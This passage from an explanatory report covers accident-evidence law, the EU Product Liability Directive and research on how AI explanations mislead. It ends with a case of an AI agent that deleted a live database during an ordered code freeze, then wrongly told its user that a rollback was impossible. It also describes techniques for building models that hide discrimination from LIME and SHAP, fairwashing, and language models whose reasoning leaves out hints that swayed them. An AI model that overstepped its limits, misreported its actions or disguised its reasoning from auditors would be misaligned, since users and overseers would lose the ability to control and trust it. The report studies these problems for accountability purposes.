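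Investigators could still replay the car's camera images with the cyclist in a different position, or in daylight, and see whether the network's driving commands changed. They would need the exact version of the network in the car, which the company might since have replaced. A replay also becomes less reliable after the first changed command. If the car brakes earlier, its cameras record different images from then on, and a simulator has to generate them. Developers can add a display of the objects the car has detected, but the display may not match what the network uses to steer.

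### Duties to report and record

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance since 2021. When Cruise filed its reports, the deadlines were one day for the first report and ten days for an update. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 allows five days for the first report of a serious crash.

Event data recorders store a car's speed, braking and seat belt use around the time of a crash. US federal law does not require carmakers to install them, but it specifies what an installed recorder must capture. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the required record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. California requires automated vehicles to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and automated vehicles there must also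 record whether the system or a person was driving.

Most of this evidence shows what the car did and who was in control. A standard event data recorder would have captured the Tempe car's speed, but not the changing classifications that explained why it failed to slow down.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The plaintiffs in Florida had to find the snapshot themselves. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, shifts some of that burden to manufacturers. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

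- **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- **Missing evidence.** If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
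- **Excessive difficulty.** Sometimes a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, especially because the product is technically complex. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for missing evidence does not expressly require bad faith, so a company in Tesla's position might not avoid it by showing that it searched honestly and failed to find the data.

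The rule on excessive difficulty could matter most for cars controlled by a single network. Suppose such a car hits a stationary van in clear daylight, and the manufacturer discloses all its data but nobody can tell why the car didn't brake. The directive's preamble says that claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. A court that considered a defect likely would then presume one, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise without knowing why the car didn't brake.

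How much the presumption helps claimants will vary by country. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts a likely defect could decide a case. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who can show that a defect is likely may hardly need the presumption.

While the directive was under negotiation, European industry groups argued that its presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof, and that broad disclosure would expose trade secrets and bring American-style litigation to Europe. They also argued that a manufacturer might have to prove that a safe product was not defective just because the product was complex. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) makes a related complaint about *Benavides*, arguing that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are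 not standard in the industry.

The European objection has some merit when a manufacturer has disclosed everything and still cannot explain a crash. But the manufacturer chose the design, decided what the car would record and can rerun the software, while an injured pedestrian can do none of this, so it seems fair for the manufacturer to bear more of the risk that the cause stays unknown. The rule also gives manufacturers a strong reason to produce explanations that clear the car, so courts will have to check whether those explanations are faithful.

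## Experiments with explanations built to mislead

Companies that explain their own systems may have something to hide. Since 2019, researchers have built biased models and misleading explanations of them to test how easily a company could hide bias. These experiments show which checks a misleading explanation could pass, but not how often companies try to mislead.

### How LIME explains a decision

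Several of the experiments involve LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single decisions by models that nobody can read directly. Suppose a lender uses it for the hypothetical applicant with two missed payments:

1. LIME creates hundreds or thousands of altered versions of her file by randomly changing the entries.
2. It runs the lender's model on each altered file and records the score.
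3. It gives each altered file a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from her real file and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, with the nearby files counting most.

The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. Because the hypothetical lender's model is itself a weighted sum, LIME would essentially recover it, including the 10 points it subtracts for each missed payment. For a more complex model, LIME depends on there being a simple formula that is roughly right for files close to hers. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that sometimes no such formula exists, and suggested telling users how well the formula fits the altered files.

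LIME can be very useful to people who want to find faults in a program. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied it to a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost only in the atheism messages.

### A biased model that looks innocent to LIME

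LIME's altered files often look unlike any real file. For example, random noise might turn two missed payments into 1.4. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to build models whose discrimination doesn't show up in LIME's explanations. Each model contains a discriminatory rule, an innocent rule and a detector trained to distinguish real files from altered ones. The model applies the discriminatory rule to files that look real and the innocent rule to the rest. LIME bases its explanation on the model's outputs for the altered files, so it describes the innocent rule.

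The researchers also targeted SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, which replaces some of a file's entries with typical values. The last two columns show how often the sensitive feature lost its place as the most important one in the explanation:

| Data | Discriminatory rule uses | Innocent rule uses | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores | Race | An invented feature | 100% | 84% |
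| 1,994 American communities | Racial makeup | An invented feature | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | Loan payments relative to income | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the full 0.42 shifted to the invented feature. The models built to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the discriminatory rule in every test case.

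SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The models built to fool it matched the discriminatory rule in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data. When the innocent rule used two invented features instead of one, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of defendants. Models designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so a company would need some idea of which tool an auditor will use.

The disguise works against a regulator who relies on the explanation tool, but a much simpler check, comparing outcomes between groups, would have exposed all of these models. On the COMPAS data, the discriminatory rule classified people by race alone, so anyone who compared the results for black and white defendants would have seen the discrimination immediately.

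### Fairwashing with a simpler model

A company can also describe its biased model with a simpler imitation that looks fairer. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named the practice and wrote a program, LaundryML, that automates it. The program searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K.

The error is the share of cases where the rules disagree with the real model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the rules give a particular result, such as a prediction of high income. K is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. A higher β produces rules that look fairer but agree with the model less often.

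In one scenario, a group of people sue and demand a single explanation that covers all of them. The researchers considered only imitations that were at most half as unfair as the real model, and chose the one that agreed with it most often:

| Prediction | Unfairness of real model | Unfairness of imitation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, from US census data | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
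| Reoffending, from ProPublica's data | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The imitation for reoffending gets about a quarter of the model's predictions wrong, so comparing the two should expose it. The one for income is harder to challenge, because it disagrees with the model in 9% of cases, and an imitation not built to mislead might do the same. An attribution tool did not expose it either, ranking gender as the least important feature in the imitation, although it was the second most important in the real model.

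Deceiving one person is easier, because the imitation only has to match the model's decision about her. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women whom the census model rejected and whose records were in parts of the data where it treated men and women differently. For each woman, LaundryML found rules that gave the same result and showed no difference between the sexes among people similar to her.

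The 2019 imitations agreed with the model slightly less often for people outside the group that sued, which suggested that auditors could expose them by testing them on new people. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) showed that such imitations can also work for new people, and even for other models.

### What one answer cannot reveal

Suppose a nightclub bouncer turns away everyone over 60 but tells a 62-year-old woman that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. She is wearing white shoes and he has refused her, so everything she can check is true. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that someone in her position can never detect the lie from a single answer.

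Suppose, for example, that the club may lawfully consider only whether guests wear white shoes, wear a hat or arrive in a group. That makes eight types of guest. A rule must admit or refuse each type, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lawful rules. Half of these refuse the woman, because each rule has an opposite that admits exactly the guests it refuses. The bouncer can therefore pick any of 128 lawful rules that fit what she saw and explain it perfectly. The same argument works for any number of lawful features.

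She could catch him by finding a 49-year-old who got in alone, without a hat and in the same shoes. The decision must then depend on something other than the lawful features. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. They prove that every discriminating model has at least one such pair and that a lawful model has none.

Finding an incoherent pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and swapped in other applicants' values for employment, sex and personal status, age, and foreigner status. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, a tester who wanted a 99% chance of finding an incoherent pair would need to try just over 100 pairs when swapping all four, and about 1,700 when swapping only sex and personal status. The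 paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. A regulator could manage that many tests, but a lender would probably block a customer who sent in hundreds of invented applications.

### Choosing among several true explanations

A company may be able to mislead people with an explanation without lying. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so whoever explains it has to choose among several defensible explanations. A bank that refuses a customer who might sue has an incentive to choose the one that is hardest to contest.

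The bank can choose among many explanations for the same decision. Four explanation tools gave clearly different attributions for the same person and model. The researchers also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. The bank can also change the comparison data or a tool's settings, and a court would have no objective basis for calling one of these choices correct.

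Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how a lender could justify its choice afterwards. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Two of the counterfactuals are:

| She would have been approved as | Entries changed | Distance from her file |
|---|---|---|
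| A man with an income of €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| A 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender's policy is to change as few entries as possible, it has to give the explanation that mentions the applicant's sex. But a lender that sees the candidate explanations before choosing a policy can say it prefers the smallest distance and give the one that leaves her sex out. Both policies are reasonable, and both explanations are true of the model.

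Bordt and his co-authors conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. This seems right for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions. It is less convincing for an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments. A fairness test of the whole model wouldn't reveal that error, but an explanation that mentioned missed payments would. The lack of a single true reason also doesn't make every explanation acceptable. LIME's explanation wrongly indicated that race had no influence, and an examiner could have shown this was false by changing the defendant's race.

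### When nobody intends to deceive

Honest companies also have to choose which explanation to send. Shanklin and colleagues showed that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so good intentions are not enough to make that choice.

An honest company's explanation may also depend on details of the model that hardly affect its decisions. Bordt and his co-authors trained two different kinds of model on diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. One likely cause is that many explanation tools test models on unrealistic files. Training does little to constrain a model's outputs on such files, so the explanation may reflect arbitrary outputs. Slack's models were designed to exploit this weakness, which ordinary models also have.

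Chance can also hide a sensitive feature. DiCE, a program for finding counterfactuals, tries random changes to a file and stops at the first set that works. Hinns and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs that were not allowed to change sensitive features, using different random starting points. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average, even though they had fewer features to choose from, because the program rarely finds the best answer. An auditor who saw only the results could not reliably tell whether a lender was hiding gender or had an unlucky random start.

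A well-meaning developer might also try several tools and keep the one whose explanations look most sensible. This would tend to discard the strange explanations that could have revealed a fault. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) treat fairwashing as a risk built into all post-hoc explanation, not just an unusual form of attack. They argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A refused applicant is misinformed whether or not the developer meant to mislead, though intent matters if a court is deciding on a penalty.

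### Comparing explanations and testing samples

People who distrust a company could pool the decisions and explanations it gives them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many people this would take. They consider explanations that describe the model only for people similar to the recipient, as LIME's do. To test such an explanation, the group needs decisions about other people it covers. If it covers one applicant in 10,000, a group of 10,000 would include only about one person it covers. Halving the share of people that each explanation covers therefore roughly doubles the number of people needed.

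That share can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example with 20 inputs, a weighted-sum explanation would either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover less than a billionth of the population. Pooling is more promising for short tables of data and explanations that cover many people, such as "We refuse everyone with two missed payments." Even then, an explanation could pass the test and still be selective. The calculation does not apply to Shapley values, which don't specify whom they cover.

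Auditors can also look for statistical signs of fairwashing. Hinns and colleagues describe one test, which checks whether an imitation model agrees with the original equally often for different groups. Suppose the real model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the imitation approves 60% of both. The imitation must be wrong about at least 20% of women but could be right about every man, and that difference looks suspicious. A careful cheat could instead approve 50% of both groups and be wrong about 10% of each. The auditor would then have to notice that the errors go against men and in favour of women. Honest imitations also normally show some difference between groups, so the test can't be conclusive.

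A company might also doctor the sample of decisions it gives an auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested whether statistics could detect this. The tests easily caught samples in which someone had altered individual people's characteristics, but they missed some other kinds of manipulation. On one dataset, manipulation could go undetected in a sample of 10% of the records but not in one of 20%. On several datasets, a company generally could not raise the disadvantaged group's approval rate to 80% of the other group's, a common threshold for fairness, without being caught.

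These tests need trustworthy data to compare the sample with. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is the company cannot detect fairwashing, and proposes adding an independent source. An auditor examining a lender, for example, might collect decision letters from applicants.

### Access to the model and cryptographic proofs

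Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can solve the problem. Even with that access, it can still be hard to prove that a company cherry-picked its explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated an auditor who received the full code of a provider that was secretly avoiding counterfactuals about sex and marital status. The provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. None of its first ten explanations contradicted this claim, and only eight of the first 100 did. The auditor also couldn't know which other methods the provider had tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect cherry-picking later.

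However, an auditor may not need to prove cherry-picking. To find out whether the model uses sex, she can change the recorded sex in real files, alone and together with other entries, and rerun the model. She needs to be sure that the company has given her the model it really uses.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cryptographic system that lets a bank prove it explained a decision correctly without revealing its model. The bank first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fits only one set of model weights but does not reveal them. For each decision, it then sends the customer the result, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method. The customer and the bank each contribute a random number, and together these determine the altered versions of the customer's file that LIME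 uses, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets an explanation it likes.

In tests with standard LIME on small neural networks, the bank's server took at most about a minute and a half to create a proof, and the customer's computer could check it in about 0.12 seconds. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the study's random forests had five or six decision trees. Larger models would presumably take longer.

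A commitment would also let applicants verify that answers came from the model used to refuse them, which would solve a problem with Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants put their own questions to a model. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could still commit to a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. One of Slack's models would pass, with a valid proof that LIME had found no influence of race.

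Commitments might therefore be most useful when combined with direct testing. An auditor could test a committed model for discrimination, and customers could later verify that the same model made their decisions. The auditor would have to use real or very realistic files, because a model that can recognise LIME's altered files could also recognise unrealistic test files.

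## Whether language models describe their own reasoning accurately

A company that makes decisions with a language model can get an explanation by asking the model, without using LIME or Shapley values. The model will produce a fluent answer in seconds, but that answer can be wrong even if nobody intends to mislead, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

### An explanation written after the fact

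A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it performs billions of calculations on all the text so far, including its own earlier output. If a model has written "refused" and someone asks why, it continues the conversation with words that fit the question. Traces of the calculations that led to "refused" remain in its internal state and may influence the explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation describes those calculations.

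Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which a model's explanation didn't match how it had found its answer. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

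Anthropic suggests that Claude described the method schools teach for addition because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic internally. The explanation is plausible and the sum is right, so a reader would have no reason to doubt either.

The same researchers also found a case where Claude's explanation was faithful. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, it wrote down the square root of 64 as a step, and its internal computation contained that step. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. If the user suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from it and wrote steps that would lead to it.

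These are single examples, and the method shows only part of a model's computation. In 2025 a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so a lender could hardly use the method to check its refusal letters.

### The hint experiment

A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Suppose they try 100 questions, the hint changes 30 answers, and 12 of the explanations for those answers mention it. The disclosure rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 questions because the hint may have had no effect on them.

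Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their prompts suggested an answer, and others contained a pattern in the positions of earlier answers. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. On questions about social groups, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype.

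Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether these chains of thought were more faithful. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

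Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. The five hints that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers:

| Hint | Share of explanations that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model itself had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
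| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. The rates also depend heavily on the experiment's set-up. One automated judge classified 69.7% of all the explanations as disclosing the hint, while a second procedure classified 82.6% of the same explanations that way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. A model's disclosure rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another, but in every experiment some explanations left out hints that had influenced the answer.

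These rates are mostly based on the models' written reasoning, but a person affected by a decision normally sees only the final answer. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The gap may be partly because Young's prompts told the models to select one answer and did not ask for reasons. Still, a lender that kept only the final answer could lose the better record of why an applicant was refused.

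Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

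It may be reasonable for a model to follow a hint, since developers train models to take users' instructions seriously. But a patient who read one of these explanations would think the diagnosis came from the symptoms.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the phrase in each question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out these phrases one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment, because a diagnosis can rest on several symptoms, and removing one might leave enough to support the same answer.

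### Predicting what a model will do next

Hint experiments test only for failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments will become less informative as hints stop changing newer models' answers. It proposes testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

Suppose an observer has to guess what the lender's model would do if the hypothetical applicant with two missed payments had missed none. An explanation that cites the missed payments suggests, correctly, that the model would approve her, but one that cites her modest income suggests that it would still refuse her, which is wrong.

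In the experiment, a language model plays the observer. It sees the original case and decision, then predicts the decision in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 similar cases without the explanations and 79 with them, that is a gain of 9 out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct. Zero means they didn't help, and a negative figure means they made predictions worse.

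Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair generally differed in one or two entries. Five models, four of them also among the 18, made the predictions. The table averages their accuracy for some of the models tested:

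| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, so more capable models did not reliably give more faithful explanations. People seem to benefit too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-explanations made human participants more accurate, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the test cases.

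A sensible explanation might help an observer even if it was unrelated to how the model reached its decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped slightly more in every family. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'; for Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

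Other models' explanations therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible description of the case, which any capable model can write. The consistent advantage of self-explanations is still evidence against the strongest form of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Some models might have gained this advantage by reading their own working, but the Gemma models, which produced no working, had it too.

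### Misleading explanations and the limits of prediction

The last column of the table shows how often all five observers made a wrong prediction after seeing an explanation. In one example from Mayne and colleagues, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

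Explanations were least useful for dilemmas like this, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on these dilemmas, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. For income, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models had trouble describing how they used important information and were not mainly hiding social bias.

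NSG tests what an explanation implies about a model's behaviour and cannot show whether the model followed the steps described. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help an observer predict its other sums perfectly, because schoolbook addition and Claude's own method give the same results. This limitation may not matter to a refused borrower, who mainly needs to know whether the decision depended on her missed payments. But an engineer trying to find out why Claude got a sum wrong could waste a lot of time looking for a carrying step.

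Models can also explain a decision with a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have altered the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were better at suggesting changes that did alter their decisions. When the models worked from a written rationale, the suggested changes were smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but they altered the decision less often. A lender that adjusted its instructions to a model until the letters explaining its decisions sounded right could therefore make those letters less accurate.

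### How people judge the explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for judging correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

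| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Seeing the working or a one-sided argument made people more willing to accept right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The second conclusion needs a larger experiment, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers and even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

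Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full working. The one-sided arguments got the highest ratings, but they could not have been a record of how the AI reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after seeing those answers.

Explanations can sway people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by language models shifted those ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers. Similarly, radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed about three in ten of its wrong diagnoses.

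### Different reasons for people with different names

The quality of a justification may also depend on who receives it. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail, usually a name, that indicated the person's sex, race, age or religion. Veldanda gave five models the same decision for both people and asked them to justify it.

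Women received justifications that averaged 17 words longer than men's and contained more separate reasons. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians. For race, the average difference in length was about two words, too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3 32B was the least consistent model, with an average gap of 74 words between the two versions, compared with 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. In the two models that Veldanda retested, telling them to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

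The study reports significant disparities on all eight of its measures, but this result is weaker than it sounds. It tests whether the absolute difference between two texts is greater than zero, and almost any two texts differ a little. It would be better to compare this difference with the difference between two names from the same group. The tests that took direction into account are more informative, but only four of 25 reached the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The result for Muslims comes from eight scenarios, and the study did not ask human readers whether the shorter justifications were worse.

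If the difference is real, it could matter a great deal in a refusal letter, because someone who receives fewer reasons has fewer facts to check and fewer grounds for an appeal. An audit that compared only the decisions would not detect the difference, because the decisions in each pair were identical.

The design of the experiment also shows that a justification can have little to do with how a decision was made. None of the models had made the decisions they justified. Veldanda also asked them to justify the opposite decision in each scenario, and they did, apart from a few technical errors.

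### When a company offers this text as its reasons

Suppose a lender lets a language model decide on loans and pastes the model's explanation into its refusal letters. The explanation may be accurate enough for American and European law, but the lender can't tell by reading it. If 6% of explanations were highly misleading, a lender that sent 10,000 letters would misinform about 600 people. Nobody has measured the rate in real lending, so it could be higher or lower.

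The lender should treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it. If the model writes that it refused an applicant because of her income, the lender can rerun her file with a higher income, and then with her original income but no missed payments. The lender should run each version many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the model refuses her in 19 of 20 runs on the original file, 18 of 20 with the higher income and 3 of 20 without the missed payments, the refusal letter should give the missed payments as the reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so the lender should also test some changes that ought to make no difference.

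This test can miss an influence because the lender has to think of everything in a file that might have mattered, whereas researchers in the hint experiment know which hint they inserted. For example, a loan officer may have typed "probably a decline" in the notes, and the model may have deferred to that comment but cited income in its explanation. The lender would discover this only by deleting the comment and checking whether the decision changed.

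The model's written reasoning might reveal such influences, so the lender should keep it, along with the file, the instructions and the exact model version. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first main stage of a model's training.

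A language model can still be useful for putting tested reasons into plain words. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this use if the wording is checked, since models can leave out or invent reasons even when given the correct ones. The check has to happen before the letter goes out, because the applicant can't run the model and has little reason to doubt a convincing letter. If the letter gives the wrong reason, she might spend a year trying to raise her income while another person's missed payments remain on her file.

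## AI agents' accounts of their own failures

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or changing files. When an agent does damage, its user can ask it what happened, and may have to decide within minutes what to do next. The agent's answer is a self-explanation, like those in the laboratory tests, but it often also includes claims about the outside world, such as whether the damage is reversible.

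### What the Replit agent wrote

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. After about nine days he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He questioned the agent and posted its answers online. Fortune (2025), Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported them:

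| What the agent wrote | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database without permission during the freeze | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable |
| The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr later gave the same figures, without saying who had counted |
| It had "destroyed months of work" | SaaStr had been building the app for about nine days |
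| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible | Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked |
| It had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing | A log could confirm the empty results but not the panic |
| The damage rated 95 on a scale of 100 | Lemkin had asked for the rating, and there was no agreed scale to check it against |

The agent correctly identified the instructions it had broken, but it was wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know, whether he could get his data back. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can compare only the statements he chose to post.

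The agent's confession to "a catastrophic failure on my part" also left out an important cause. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which the agent could change directly. Replit started separating the two within days. Someone who accepted the agent's explanation might have tried to make the agent more obedient and left the live data within its reach.

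### Lie, error or guess

SaaStr writes that the agent "lied" about the rollback, putting the word in quotation marks. A person lies by saying something they believe is false in order to deceive. It is unclear how far that definition fits a language model, but one can still ask what information the agent had when it wrote that a rollback was impossible.

The agent's log could help to establish whether it lied. If the agent had found a usable backup and then denied that it existed, "lie" would be a reasonable word. If a command had wrongly returned no backups, the agent would have passed on an error, and if it had not checked, it would have been guessing.

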